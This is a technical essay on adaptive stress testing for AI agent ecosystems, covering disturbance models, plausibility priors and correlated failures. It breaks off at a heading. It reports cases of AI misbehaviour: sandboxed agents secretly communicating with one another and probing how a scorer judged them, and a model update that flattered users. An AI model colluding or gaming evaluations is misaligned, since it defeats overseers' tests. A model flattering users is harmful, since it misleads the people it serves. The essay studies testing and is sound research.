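# Disturbance models and plausibility priors in the search for failures of agent ecosystems

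## How adaptive stress testing uses a disturbance model

Adaptive stress testing (AST) is a method for finding out how a system can fail before anyone relies on it. Researchers at NASA, Stanford University and several other institutions developed it for aircraft collision avoidance, and others have since applied it to self-driving cars, small drones and ships. Engineers build a simulation of the system and its surroundings, and a search algorithm looks for the most likely sequence of events that ends in a failure. The likelihood of a sequence comes from a disturbance model, which is a probability distribution over the things that can go wrong, or merely vary, around the system.

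For aircraft, the developers could take much of that distribution from a model learned from radar records of real flights. AI agents are programs that use a language model to carry out tasks by sending messages and operating software tools. They increasingly interact with one another, but no accepted distribution of disturbances exists for them. Nobody has established how often an agent misreads a message, or how an update changes its behavior. A search for the most likely failure among such agents therefore needs a plausibility prior, which is a distribution or score, chosen before the search, that ranks disturbances by how believable they are. How to obtain this prior and how much the reported failures depend on it are open questions.

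### The parts of a test

*Adaptive Stress Testing* (Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues, 2018) describes a simulator with two parts. The system under test is the part whose failures the testers want to find. The environment is everything else in the simulation, and it responds to the system's actions and to disturbances. A disturbance is anything outside the system under test that can vary and affect it, such as a gust of wind or a pedestrian's next step. An introduction to the field by the Stanford AI Lab also counts the behavior of other agents as a disturbance, which matters for agent ecosystems.

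An agent ecosystem consists of many AI agents, often from different developers, that interact with each other, with users and with shared tools. Suppose a user asks a booking agent to reserve a hotel room. The booking agent exchanges messages with the hotel's agent and pays through a third company's tool. If testers want to know how the booking agent might come to charge the card twice for one stay, the booking agent is the system under test. The disturbances are the user's wording, the hotel agent's replies, the payment tool's delays and an overnight update to the model behind the hotel's agent. The testers choose what the system under test includes. If they care about failures of the two agents as a pair, it includes both, and the hotel agent's replies are no longer disturbances.

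The tool in *Observability and Fault Injection for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems in Software Engineering* (2026) can already disturb such systems by injecting faults into messages between agents, calls to a language model and calls to tools. To turn a collection of faults into a disturbance model, testers must also give them probabilities. In a simple example, *ReliabilityBench* (2026), a test suite for agents, uses a hand-set chance of a fault at each tool call of 5–10% for light stress, 15–20% for medium and 25–30% for heavy. These figures define levels of stress, so a tester who wanted to know what is likely in real use would still have to find out which level, if any, matches a real payment tool.

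A disturbance model is usually written p(x | s), the probability of disturbance x when the simulation is in state s. For continuous quantities, such as a delay in seconds, p is a probability density. Lee and colleagues allow the model to come from expert knowledge or from data.

### Three different tasks

*A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation* (Corso, Moss and colleagues, 2020) distinguishes three tasks that are easy to confuse. Here, **x** is a whole sequence of disturbances and p(**x**) is its probability.

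- Falsification means finding any **x** that makes the system violate its specification. The definition contains no p, so this task needs no disturbance model.
- Most likely failure analysis means finding, among all the sequences that cause a failure, the one with the highest p(**x**). That sequence is the most likely failure. It has no meaning without a disturbance model, and it is what AST looks for.
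- Failure probability estimation means computing the chance that any failure happens at all, which is the total probability of every failing **x**. This needs a disturbance model too.

Suppose the hotel simulation contains exactly eleven failing paths, one with probability 0.045 and ten with probability 0.02 each. Falsification is complete once it finds any of them. The most likely failure is the path with probability 0.045. The total probability of failure is 0.245, and 0.2 of that comes from the ten paths that a search for the most likely failure would leave out.

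Falsification still involves a crude judgment of plausibility, because someone has to decide which disturbances the search may use. The search then treats all permitted disturbances equally and ignores the rest. Lipkis and Agogino (2023), in *Discovery and Analysis of Rare High-Impact Failure Modes Using Adversarial RL-Informed Sampling*, observe that testers who pit a simulated opponent against a controller must restrict the opponent to find realistic failures, and often do so with a handpicked rule. AST replaces that rule with a graded penalty.

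Estimating the total probability of failure takes extra work, because a search that steers towards failures finds them far more often than the disturbance model alone would produce them. Importance sampling corrects for this by weighting each sampled failure by its probability under the disturbance model divided by its probability under the distribution that generated it. In slides on the same work, Lipkis and Agogino tested this on a runway problem with a known failure probability of about 4.0 × 10⁻¹³. Plain random simulation would need about 2.5 trillion runs, on average, to produce one such failure. With 10 million samples drawn around the failures that AST had learned to cause, they estimated 3.3 × 10⁻¹³, with a standard error of 1.4 × 10⁻¹³, which is a good result for so rare an event. However, every weight depends on the disturbance model, so errors in the model carry over into the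 estimate.

### Why likelihood entered the search

Lee and colleagues want the most likely failure instead of just any failure because, in many domains, the search can almost always find some failure. In their example, an oncoming car swerves into the lane at the last moment. No driving software could avoid the crash, so engineers learn almost nothing from it. Similarly, in the hotel booking, the payment company could charge the card twice whatever the booking agent does, and a search that ignored probability could stop there.

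The problem gets worse as the environment becomes more open, because each extra actor in the simulation adds ways to force a failure, many of them bizarre. The Stanford AI Lab describes a search that made an adaptive cruise control system fail through complicated movements of the car in front, which ordinary sampling would rarely produce. Corso, Kochenderfer and Lee (2020) criticize traditional falsification for ignoring how probable its failures are. Assigning a probability to each disturbance lets the search favor likely causes of failure, such as a timeout, over unlikely ones, such as a conspiracy among agents.

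### The objective and the reward

Let E be the set of states that count as failures. For a path of n steps, AST solves the following problem:

maximize p(x₁ | s₁) × p(x₂ | s₂) × … × p(xₙ | sₙ), subject to sₙ₊₁ ∈ E

Adaptive stress testing searches for the disturbances that lead to a failure and have the largest product of probabilities. The starting state is fixed, and the product doesn't include its probability, so a failure can look likely simply because the search began in an unlikely state. Lee and colleagues, for example, found an aircraft encounter where it was unclear how the planes could have reached their starting positions.

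To solve the problem they use reinforcement learning, a trial-and-error method in which an algorithm learns to choose actions that bring a high total reward. The actions here are disturbances. The reward has three parts:

- If the run ends in a failure, the algorithm receives a fixed bonus, R_E.
- If the run ends without one, it receives −d, where d is the miss distance, a measure of how close the run came to failing.
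- At every other step it receives log p(x | s), the logarithm of the probability of the disturbance it has just chosen.

Adaptive stress testing uses the logarithm because reinforcement learning adds rewards, whereas the probability of a path is the product of the probabilities of its steps. A failure in the hotel example might take three steps, with invented probabilities. The user makes a routine request (0.9). The payment tool takes the money, but its confirmation times out (0.1). The hotel's agent, working from a stale record, replies that it has no booking (0.5). The booking agent then pays again, and the run ends in failure.

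The product is 0.9 × 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.045. Their natural logarithms are about −0.11, −2.30 and −0.69, which add up to −3.10, the logarithm of 0.045. Another failing path with probabilities 0.5, 0.5 and 0.2 has a product of 0.05 and a sum of about −3.00, so it ranks slightly higher on either scale. Lee and colleagues justify switching between sum and product by the convexity of the logarithm, but the logarithm preserves the ranking simply because it is an increasing function.

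The miss distance matters early in the search, when the algorithm has found no failures and needs a way to tell which runs came closer to one. The distance between two aircraft is an obvious measure, but payments have no equivalent, so testers of agents would have to invent one, perhaps the number of checks the agent still had to pass before making a second charge. When no such measure is available, Lee and colleagues suggest a large constant penalty, which makes the search slower. Their reward also does not depend on how severe a failure is. Once the algorithm has found a failure, it looks only for more likely paths to failure, so it treats a second charge of $20 the same as one of $20,000.

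### How large the bonus has to be

Every step lowers the total reward, and unlikely steps lower it the most. An uneventful booking whose three steps each have probability 0.9 loses only 0.32 from those steps. If it ends with a miss distance d of 1 and the failure bonus R_E is zero, the uneventful run scores −1.32 and the double charge scores −3.10, so the algorithm learns not to disturb the booking agent. For the double charge to score higher, R_E + d must exceed the difference between the two runs' sums of log probabilities, which is about 2.79.

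That threshold rises as failures become rarer. A failing path with a probability of one in a million has a log probability of about −13.8, so it needs a gap of about 13.5 over the same uneventful run. Testers don't know beforehand how improbable the most likely failure is, so they set the gap very high. Koren, Corso and Kochenderfer (2020), in *The Adaptive Stress Testing Formulation*, use an equivalent version in which a failure earns zero and a run without one incurs a large penalty. They set that penalty at 10,000 for balancing a pole on a cart and at infinity for aircraft. With a gap that large, any failure scores higher than any run without one, and likelihood only determines how failures rank against each other.

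The survey by Corso, Moss and colleagues gives a similar objective, in which the search minimizes a measure of safety minus λp(**x**) and the user picks the weight λ. It also gives a piecewise version that counts likelihood only for paths that fail. According to the Stanford AI Lab, the piecewise version is ideal, though the weighted one may be easier to optimize. In the weighted version, changing λ can change which failure ranks first, even with the same disturbance model.

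Adaptive stress testing does not require access to the system's internal state. Lee and colleagues tested collision avoidance software that they had only as a compiled program with hidden state. Their algorithm chose seeds for the simulator's random number generator, and the simulator returned the likelihood of each step, the miss distance and whether a failure had occurred. This works only if the same seeds always reproduce the same run. An ecosystem that includes another company's hosted agent would not meet this condition unless the testers could also control that agent's randomness.

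### Independence over time

The product in the objective depends on Lee and colleagues' assumption that disturbances are independent across time given the current state, so earlier steps matter only through that state. Corso, Moss and colleagues explain that if disturbances depend on one another in other ways, testers need a distribution over whole sequences, which is much harder to specify.

In the hotel example, assuming independence can make a failure look much less likely than it is. Suppose the payment tool times out on 5% of calls. If the timeouts are independent, the probability of three in a row is 0.05³, or 1 in 8,000. But real timeouts tend to come in outages. If each timeout makes the next one 90% likely, the probability is 0.05 × 0.9 × 0.9, or about 1 in 25, and a failure that AST would have ranked far down the list moves near the top. Adding a state variable that records whether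 an outage is in progress fixes this by letting p(x | s) depend on it, but only dependencies that somebody has thought of can be handled this way. Lipkis and Agogino warn, in discussing plain random sampling, that neglecting even a small correlation between steps can make a real failure impossible to discover.

### The mode of the failures

Suppose we ran the disturbance model forever and kept only the runs that fail. In the resulting distribution, each failing path has probability p(**x**) divided by the total probability of failure, and every other path has probability zero. Since the divisor is the same for every failing path, the one with the highest p(**x**) is the mode, or peak, of this distribution. AST returns that mode, or a local peak if the search gets stuck.

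The most likely failure path can be a poor guide to the other failures. Lipkis and Agogino point out that, with enough training, the best few results of an AST search will all be minor variations of the same failure. *Model-based Validation as Probabilistic Inference* (2023) raises the same objection to falsification methods generally, that they tend to converge on a single path. Koren and colleagues see a benefit in finding the most likely path, because its probability is an upper bound on that of every other failure path. This bound holds provided the search has found the real maximum and the models of all the actors are accurate. It doesn't usefully limit the total probability of failure, as the ten paths at 0.02 show.

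The probability of the path the search returns is also easy to misread. A run of 50 steps in which every disturbance has a probability of 0.9 has an overall probability of about 0.005, although nothing unusual happens in it. If the disturbances are continuous, the value is a probability density rather than a probability. Lipkis and Agogino caution that readers can easily mistake such values for evidence of exceptionally low risk.

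### A current application

In *Co-simulation-Based Safety-Assessment of Black-Box Maritime Cyber-Physical Systems*, Sitorus, Tràn and colleagues (2026) applied AST to a ship's collision avoidance system, using a learning algorithm to steer two other vessels. The algorithm caused a collision with the ship under test in 68 of 100 traffic cases. They state the same objective as Lee and colleagues, but their step reward contains no model of how ships really behave. It scores each change of course against a bell-shaped curve centered on no change, which they chose by hand, and the same change is penalized more late in a run than early. A second term rewards the other vessels for heading towards an interception. The curve keeps the steering smooth, which makes it look more realistic, but the 68 collisions don't show how often a real crew would steer that way.

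## What can vary in an agent ecosystem

The ship simulation had one kind of disturbance, another vessel's change of course, which its designers could describe with a single curve. An agent ecosystem has at least four kinds: the actions of other agents, updates to models, prompts and tools, the actions of users, and faults in the shared infrastructure. They occur on different timescales. A message may arrive every few seconds, while a major model update may come every few months and affect every agent that uses the model.

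For each kind, testers have to decide what counts as one draw from the disturbance model, meaning one value of x in p(x | s). They also need records of how often each value occurs, and some reason to believe those frequencies still hold.

### Actions of other agents

One draw is what another agent does next, which could be a message, a tool call or no reply. The hotel's agent might confirm the room, ask for the dates again or reply that it has no booking. These draws happen at every step, so a single task can contain dozens.

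Language models choose their words partly at random, so the same agent can act differently in the same situation. Lee (2026), in *Capable but Unreliable*, analyzed 22 models that attempted 108 tool-use tasks three times each. In 22.5% of model-task pairs, the model succeeded on some attempts and failed on others. Even if a hotel agent's model, instructions and input are fixed, its replies therefore need to be described by a distribution rather than a script.

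Logs of messages and tool calls are the natural records for estimating how often agents behave in a particular way, but each company usually keeps its own. A hotel can look up why its agent lost a booking, while the booking agent's developer sees only the reply. Someone would have to match both sets of logs to learn how the two agents behave together. Even then, the estimated frequencies would describe particular versions of both agents and might no longer hold after the next update.

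### Updates

A draw can be an update, which is a new version of a model, a change to its instructions or a change to a tool. Unlike a message, an update changes the distribution of all later draws. After an update to the hotel agent's model, every probability that testers have estimated for that agent may be wrong.

On April 25, 2025, OpenAI finished rolling out an update to GPT-4o that made the model noticeably more sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts and urged them towards impulsive actions. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. The update was a single draw from a distribution of model behavior, shared by everyone who used the new version.

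OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains why the company's tests failed to catch a sycophantic model update. Standard evaluations generally looked good, and users in a small trial seemed to like the new version. Some expert testers felt the model's behavior was slightly off, but OpenAI launched it anyway. The update combined several changes, including a new training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they may have made the model sycophantic, an effect that the frequencies of the separate changes would not have predicted.

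OpenAI counted five major updates to GPT-4o's personality and helpfulness in about a year. If we treat these updates as comparable and count one as bad, the estimated chance of a bad update is 20%, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.5% to 72%. Records from other companies would narrow the interval only if their updates were comparable too, which is doubtful because developers usually release an update to do something earlier versions did not. Release notes also tend to describe what the developers intended. OpenAI had expected the bad update to be fairly subtle, and admitted that its notes lacked enough detail.

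Smaller updates can be just as hard to trace. In spring 2026, users of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, complained that it had got worse. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces the complaints to three changes: a lower default for how long the model reasons, a bug that deleted earlier reasoning, and an instruction to keep answers short. The changes reached different users at different times, so together they looked like a broad, inconsistent decline. Anthropic's evaluations did not reproduce the problems at first. Anyone who estimated p(x | s) from logs of those weeks would have unknowingly mixed several distributions.

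A failure's ranking also depends on where testers put a model update in the simulation. Suppose a booking takes three minutes and the hotel agent's model gets five major updates a year. The chance that an update lands during a given booking is about 3 in 100,000. The natural logarithm of that is about −10.5, which would push any failure involving the update far down the ranking. But the sycophantic version of GPT-4o was in use for about four days, or 1% of a year, so a booking was much more likely to begin under the faulty version than to coincide with its arrival. If testers instead make the faulty version part of the starting state, the ranking ignores how unlikely that version was, because the product of probabilities leaves out the starting state. It is better to draw the version in use when the booking begins and include the probability of that draw in the product.

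### User actions

One draw is a user's request, answer to an agent's question, or action, such as pressing the payment button twice. Each task has at least one draw. Logs of user conversations can supply many examples, but people change what they use AI for. OpenAI noted in the same 2025 post that people had started to use ChatGPT for deeply personal advice, which it had seen less of a year earlier.

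Users' behavior also depends on the product. When Anthropic lowered Claude Code's default reasoning setting, it redesigned the interface to remind people that they could change it back, but most kept the default. Their logged settings would therefore reflect Anthropic's choice more than users' preferences. If the booking agent takes thirty seconds to confirm a room, some users will assume that it has failed and ask again, a disturbance that could lead to a second charge. A faster agent would receive fewer repeated requests, so logs from the slow agent would overstate how likely this failure is for the faster one.

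### Infrastructure faults

One draw is the start of a fault, how long it lasts, and what it affects. Of the four kinds of draw, this is the most like weather, because faults recur often enough to count. Outage.Report's *Is ChatGPT down?*, a page that tracks user reports, lists 22 ChatGPT incidents in the twelve months to September 3, 2026. They lasted about an hour on average and totaled 22.5 hours, or 0.26% of the year.

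Engineers keep more detailed records. *Enhancing reliability in AI inference services* (2025) sorts 156 high-severity incidents in services that run language models into failures of infrastructure, model configuration, the software that runs the model, and operations. *An Empirical Study of Production Incidents in Generative AI Cloud Services* (2025) compares incidents in generative AI services with those in other cloud services. Records of severe incidents leave out the brief timeouts and slow replies that an agent probably meets far more often. Companies also keep changing their hardware and software. Last year's outages are decent evidence about next year's, but they provide little evidence about a service that has since moved to a new data center.

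### The prior in a chaos test

Testers use a prior even if they don't mention one. If they run an agent through 100 test cases and report the share it passes, they have in effect given each case a probability of 1% and everything else zero.

Lee, Kim and Woo (2026), in *MA-Mesh*, provide a more elaborate example. MA-Mesh is a framework that monitors a team of agents and replaces any that stop responding or repeatedly do poor work. To test it, the researchers borrowed chaos engineering, the practice of deliberately breaking parts of a system to see whether the rest copes. They ran four main tests:

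- In agent chaos, they terminated each agent independently with a probability of 30%.
- In prompt chaos, they corrupted the prompts of 20% of the agents. For each affected agent they chose uniformly at random between shuffling the words, deleting 60% of them and replacing 60% of them with random characters.
- In I/O chaos, they did the same to the agents' outputs.
- In compound chaos, they drew all three kinds independently for each agent, with a probability of 20% each.

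Under compound chaos, MA-Mesh reached 66% accuracy on a set of programming tasks, while the next best method reached 26%. These figures are averages over a particular distribution of faults. Lee, Kim and Woo's goal also depends on a distribution, because they define it as the best expected performance under "system uncertainty".

Under the uniform choice, a prompt is as likely to lose 60% of its words to random characters as to arrive with all its words in the wrong order. The paper gives no frequencies from real systems to support this, and both faults are surely much rarer than a prompt with last month's date. The four tests also assign zero probability to a fluent message that quotes the wrong price.

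Because the draws are independent, no single disturbance affects two agents at once. This matters especially for MA-Mesh, because replacing a failed agent only helps if whatever stopped it doesn't also stop the replacement. In the main experiments every agent ran on the same model, gpt-4.1-mini, so an outage of that model would have stopped the agents and their replacements together. The researchers acknowledge assuming that the monitoring and replacement components stay available throughout.

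The researchers also made sure that each run affected at least one agent. In a team of five with a termination rate of 30%, 17% of runs would otherwise have no terminations. Redrawing those runs would raise the average number of terminated agents from 1.5 to 1.8. Requiring at least one affected agent is sensible for studying recovery, but the resulting accuracy excludes runs without a disturbance.

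Lee, Kim and Woo also tested other termination rates. On the same programming tasks, MA-Mesh's accuracy was 66% at a rate of 20%, 69% at 40% and 68% at 60%, so its performance hardly changed with the rate. The rate would matter much more in a search for the most likely failure. At 30%, each further termination multiplies the probability of a path by 0.3/0.7, or about 0.43, so the search would tend to return failures that need few terminations. At 60%, which the testers chose to represent severe stress, the factor is 0.6/0.4, or 1.5, and the most likely pattern is that every agent stops.

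### Failures that come together

Suppose ten agents check the same work, and each fails on 1% of demands, where a demand is one occasion when the agent has to do its job. If they fail independently, all ten fail on the same demand with probability 0.01¹⁰, or 10⁻²⁰. At a billion demands per second, this would happen about once every 3,000 years.

Reliability engineers distrust numbers like this and often correct them with a beta factor. *Per-State Signatures and Mean Time-to-Failure* (2026) defines it as the fraction of a component's failure rate that comes from common causes, which are events that make the whole group fail. If a tenth of each agent's failures have a common cause, the beta factor is 0.1, and the common cause occurs on 0.1 × 0.01 = 0.001 of demands. The probability that all ten agents fail together is then about 10⁻³, which is 10¹⁷ times higher than before. Independent failures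 add less than 10⁻²⁰. Adding another ninety agents would not help, since the common cause would make all hundred fail.

The distrust has an experimental basis. *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?* (Ghanem and Al-Bander, 2026) recounts a study by Knight and Leveson of 27 programs that different people had written independently to the same specification. The programs failed together far more often than they would have if their failures were independent. Later theorists attributed this to some inputs being hard for everyone, which can make programs fail together even if they share no code.

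AI agents often share parts as well. Ghanem and Al-Bander apply the beta factor to an AI agent and a second AI that audits it. Both may use the same model family, alignment data, tools, safety filters and hosting, and each shared part makes it more likely that they miss the same fault for the same reason. Their illustration uses an assumed, not measured, common share of 0.90 for an auditor from the same model family. *More Agents, More Reliable?* (2026) similarly separates shared from independent failures for three agents whose answers are combined by majority vote.

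How large is the common share in practice? For two agents with the same failure rate p, the formula that Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, use for the probability of a joint error reduces to

p² + ρp(1 − p)

where ρ is the correlation between their errors. The ten-agent example implies a ρ of about 0.1 for each pair. Gorbett and colleagues tested 15 models on claims that were either true or false, and in one version of the test, which read each verdict from the model's internal activity, they found an average correlation of 0.36 within a model family and 0.26 across families. If those values carried over to two agents that each fail on 1% of demands, the agents would fail together on 0.37% or 0.27% of demands, compared with 0.01% under independence.

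Choosing a second model from another family, which lowers the correlation between the two models' failures, should help more when failures are rare. Gorbett and colleagues conclude that it helps little, because joint errors fell only from 9.8% to 8.9% of false claims. But their models made many mistakes, so many would have overlapped by chance. If each model fails with probability p, two independent models both fail with probability p². When failures are rare, p² is tiny and nearly all joint failures come from the correlation.

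Other studies also find strong correlations between models' errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) finds that errors are more correlated between models that are individually accurate, and between models that share a developer or a base architecture. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) examines forecasts by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions and finds a mean error correlation of 0.77, compared with a typical 0.1 to 0.3 between human forecasters.

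Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, proves that groups of models with the same error rates and pairwise correlations can still differ in how often every model is wrong. Chen also measured how often this happened for 67 models on 330 mathematics problems. All 67 failed on 17 problems (5.2%), while a standard statistical model fitted to the pairwise data predicted 2.3%. Seventeen is a small number, and an error in the answer key would look the same as an error shared by all the models.

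Still, *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) found a similar excess on a different task. Nine models from seven families judged how pairs of sentences relate to each other, for example whether one follows from the other. All nine disagreed with the majority of human annotators on 51 of 1,000 items. If the models' disagreements with the majority were independent, fewer than one such item would be expected. Together, the nine models carried about as much information as two independent ones.

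These experiments tested models one at a time on fixed questions, so they measure shared mistakes rather than how agents behave at work. I consider them good evidence against independence but weak evidence for any particular beta factor.

The most obvious common causes of failure are in infrastructure. According to IsAIDownNow's *Claude problems on 23 November 2026* (2026), errors rose for Claude Fable 5.2, Opus 5.5, Haiku 5.5 and other Anthropic models in one incident that lasted 1 hour and 18 minutes. Switching an agent from one of these models to another would not have reliably avoided the errors.

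Sometimes nobody can tell whether simultaneous outages had a common cause. CircleID's *ChatGPT, Claude and Grok Suffer Overlapping Service Outages* describes disruptions at three competing services on September 3, 2026. The providers had identified no shared cause. If each service were independently down 0.26% of the time, all three would be down together for about half a second a year. Coincidence is therefore hard to believe, although the 0.26% is ChatGPT's figure and the other two services may be less reliable.

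Agents can also fail together because they influence one another. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2025), in *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems*, use "monoculture collapse" for agents on similar models that fail from a common cause, a weakness they share, and "conformity bias" for agents that reinforce one another's errors instead of checking them independently. In the hotel example, one agent's mistaken claim that the payment failed might persuade two others, even if they run on unrelated models. A beta factor doesn't describe this well, because the number of agents that fail depends partly on the order in which they speak.

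### Agents that remember

An agent with memory bases its next action on earlier messages, so multiplying the probabilities of successive steps is valid only if the state includes that memory.

Lee measured how strongly one step can affect the next. For each task, Lee identified the tools that most successful runs used and counted a call to any other tool as off-path. After one off-path call, the next call was 22.7 percentage points more likely to be off-path. If the chance is 20% after a normal call and 42.7% after an off-path one, the probability of three off-path calls in a row is 0.2 × 0.427 × 0.427, or 3.6%, compared with 0.8% for independent draws. Part of the pattern might come from some runs being harder than others, but treating calls as independent would still be wrong.

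The Claude Code bug shows how obscure the relevant history can be. Anthropic meant to delete old reasoning once, when a user returned to a session that had been idle for more than an hour. Instead, the software deleted it again at every later turn, which made the agent forgetful and repetitive. To model this, testers would have needed a state variable recording whether the session had ever been idle that long, and nobody would have thought to include one before the bug was found.

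Testers would not have to guess if they made the whole transcript part of the state, but almost every long transcript is unique, so they would rarely have past cases of the same state to count. They would instead need a model that generalizes from similar histories, and the probabilities would then depend on which histories that model treats as similar. Memory can also last between tasks. A hotel agent that remembers last week's dispute may handle today's booking differently, and a simulation that wipes the agent's memory before each run cannot reproduce that difference.

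### Agents that react to the system or the test

Another agent's behavior can depend on the design of the system under test, whereas a gust of wind does not depend on which autopilot an aircraft carries. A disturbance model of other agents that fits one design may therefore not fit another.

Suppose the testers try to fix the double charge by making the booking agent ask the hotel three times for confirmation before it pays again. The hotel's agent might take the repeated questions for a sign of fraud and cancel the reservation. Logs from the old version would not contain this response, because the old version never asked three times. Even if p(x | s) depends on the booking agent's latest message, the testers can't estimate it from data when nobody has observed a reply to that message. If they compare the two versions under the same disturbance model, they assume that the hotel's agent will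 treat both alike, and they could easily approve a repair that creates a new failure.

Agents may also react to being tested. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) reports that METR and Redwood Research, two AI safety research organizations, found that about 1,200 supposedly isolated OpenAI agents had communicated with one another and had tried to learn how an automatic scorer judged them. Separate sandboxes are thus not enough to justify assuming independent draws. If agents adapt to how a test is scored, changing the definition of failure can also change their behavior, so testers cannot settle the disturbance model before deciding which failures to look for.

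## What it means to call a failure plausible

Records from agent ecosystems are too sparse, and go out of date too quickly, to supply most of the probabilities that adaptive stress testing needs. When testers have no counts from which to estimate a failure's probability, they often call the failure "plausible" instead. The word can mean at least five things, and a failure that is plausible in one sense may be very implausible in another.

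In the hotel example, a timeout and a denied booking led the booking agent to pay twice. A tester who calls this double charge plausible could mean any of the following:

- **Frequency in deployment:** it happens in a certain share of real bookings.
- **Degree of belief:** the tester would bet on it at certain odds.
- **Resemblance:** it looks like failures that have really happened.
- **Coherence:** each event gives a good reason for the next.
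- **Not being ruled out:** nothing the tester knows would prevent it.

### What would show each claim to be wrong

Testers can settle a claim about frequency by counting. If they estimate that 5% of calls time out and the logs record 100 timeouts in 10,000 calls, the estimate is wrong, provided the logs come from the same versions of the software.

A degree of belief is harder to refute. Someone who gives the double charge a 1% chance on a particular booking, and then sees it happen, may just have been unlucky. *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning* (Tversky and Kahneman, 1983) points out that people with different knowledge may assign different probabilities to the same event, so no single value is correct for everyone. We can still catch a mistake if a person's probabilities contradict one another, or if events the person rates at 1% turn out, over many judgments, to happen 10% of the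 time.

To test resemblance, people who know the real failures can try to pick them out from simulated ones. If they succeed reliably, the simulated failures don't resemble the real ones closely enough. Frequency doesn't measure resemblance, because typical things can be rare. Tversky and Kahneman asked 105 Stanford students whether weighing between 124 and 125 pounds or more than 135 pounds was more representative of a female student there, and 68% chose the narrow range. In another group, 78% correctly answered that more women would weigh over 135 pounds.

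Coherence concerns the links between events. In *The plausibility transition model for sensemaking*, Klein, Jalaeian and colleagues (2023) analyzed 23 cases of people trying to understand complex situations and concluded that people build a story as a string of transitions and judge each one. In an example from the research they review, it makes sense for a bottle to roll off a shelf and smash, but not to roll off and melt. One bad link is enough to show that a story is incoherent. If the booking agent doesn't read the hotel's reply before it pays again, the reply can't be the reason for the second charge, although the second charge may still occur.

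In one sense, a failure is plausible if no known fact rules it out. A double charge for a booking isn't plausible in this sense if testers know that the payment tool refuses to charge the same booking number twice. Dubois and Prade, in *Possibility Theory and Its Applications*, call the underlying idea the principle of minimal specificity: a hypothesis may be excluded only if it is known to be impossible. So the less a tester knows, the more failures are plausible. *Plausibility indications in future scenarios* (2013) sets a stricter test, in which a scenario needs enough evidence to count as "occurrable". Two testers who know equally little about a new agent could therefore disagree about whether a failure is plausible if they use different standards.

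### The conjunction fallacy

Resemblance and coherence can both mislead people about probability, so a search that returns a detailed story may lead them to overestimate how probable the failure is. In July 1982, Tversky and Kahneman questioned 115 participants at a forecasting congress in Istanbul, most of them professional analysts. One group estimated the probability that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. The other group estimated the probability of both a Russian invasion of Poland and a complete suspension of relations. The geometric mean of the estimates was 0.14% for the suspension alone and 0.47% for both events.

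These estimates can't both be right, because every future with an invasion and a suspension is also a future with a suspension. Rating a combination of events as more probable than one of its parts is the conjunction fallacy.

The invasion made the story more convincing because it supplied a cause. In another experiment, 58% of students thought a man was more likely to have had a heart attack and be over 55 than simply to have had a heart attack. When the researchers applied the age to a second, unrelated man instead, the error rate fell to 29%.

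A path found by AST is a detailed story, and the detail can make a failure seem more likely than it is. "The confirmation times out, the hotel's agent reads a stale record, and the booking agent charges the card twice" sounds more like something an engineer has seen than "The booking agent charges the card twice," yet it is only one of the ways the double charge can happen. In the simulation with eleven failing paths, the most likely path accounted for less than a fifth of the total probability of failure. Tversky and Kahneman warn that thinking in scenarios makes an outcome reached by a series of likely steps seem more probable than an equally probable outcome that can come about in many unlikely ways.

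Reviewers could guard against this by estimating the short description before they see the long one. *Burdensome Details*, a forum post about forecasts of the future, suggests another habit, asking where each specific detail came from. Detail also causes a problem when working with probabilities, because recording the exact time of every message would lower the likelihood of any path that contains a message.

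Replacing probability with a looser notion of plausibility doesn't make the conjunction fallacy acceptable. In *Plausibility Measures*, Friedman and Halpern (2013) study a very general family of scores for uncertainty. Under every score in the family, a set of outcomes must be at least as plausible as any of its subsets. Human judgments of resemblance and coherence break this rule, so no score in the family can represent them.

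These judgments are also hard to use in a search that scores one step at a time. Tversky and Kahneman conclude that no product, sum, minimum or weighted average of people's ratings of the parts will reproduce their rating of the whole, because the rating depends on how the parts fit together. A judge could rate each finished path, but AST would then lose the feedback it now gets at every step. Scoring each transition separately would restore that feedback, but the search could then raise its score by inserting an explanatory event wherever a story jumps abruptly, even though the added event makes the path less probable.

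### Three alternatives to a single probability

AST needs a score for each disturbance and a rule for combining scores along a path. Comparing failure classes, which are sets of failing paths with a shared cause, also requires a rule for combining the scores of separate paths. If the scores are probabilities, testers multiply them along each path and add the results across paths.

#### Possibility theory

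In possibility theory, each option gets a degree from 0 (impossible) to 1 (fully possible), and at least one option must get 1. A set of options is as possible as its most possible member. Suppose testers give the hotel agent's replies these degrees: confirming the room 1, asking for the dates again 1, denying the booking 0.4, and canceling it 0.1. The possibility of a harmful reply, meaning a denial or a cancellation, is the larger of their two degrees, 0.4, rather than their sum, 0.5. The necessity of an outcome is 1 minus the possibility of its opposite, so the necessity of a harmless reply is 0.6.

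Testers who know nothing about the hotel's agent can give all four replies a plausibility of 1. If they instead gave each reply a probability of 25%, they would be claiming that the agent denies bookings as often as it confirms them.

*40 Years of Research in Possibilistic Logic* (Dubois and Prade, 2025) gives a chain rule for a sequence of steps that uses either the product or the minimum. With the product, AST would work almost as before, because it could still add logarithms. Long uneventful runs would score higher than they do with ordinary probabilities, because fifty steps with a possibility of 1 still have a combined possibility of 1, while ordinary probabilities shrink with every step. But multiplication only makes sense if the degrees have a numerical meaning, which they lack when a tester writes 0.4 only to mean "less possible than 1".

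Using the minimum is easier for testers because they only have to rank disturbances. A path is then as possible as its least possible step, so a path with one step at 0.4 ties with a path that has five such steps, if neither has a lower step. Dubois and Prade describe the same problem in logical proofs, where one weak premise counts the same as several equally weak ones. They solve it by keeping the whole list of weights and comparing lists entry by entry, the way words are ordered in a dictionary. A search that used the minimum would also have to store the lowest degree so far, since reinforcement learning adds up rewards rather than taking their minimum.

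#### Ranking functions

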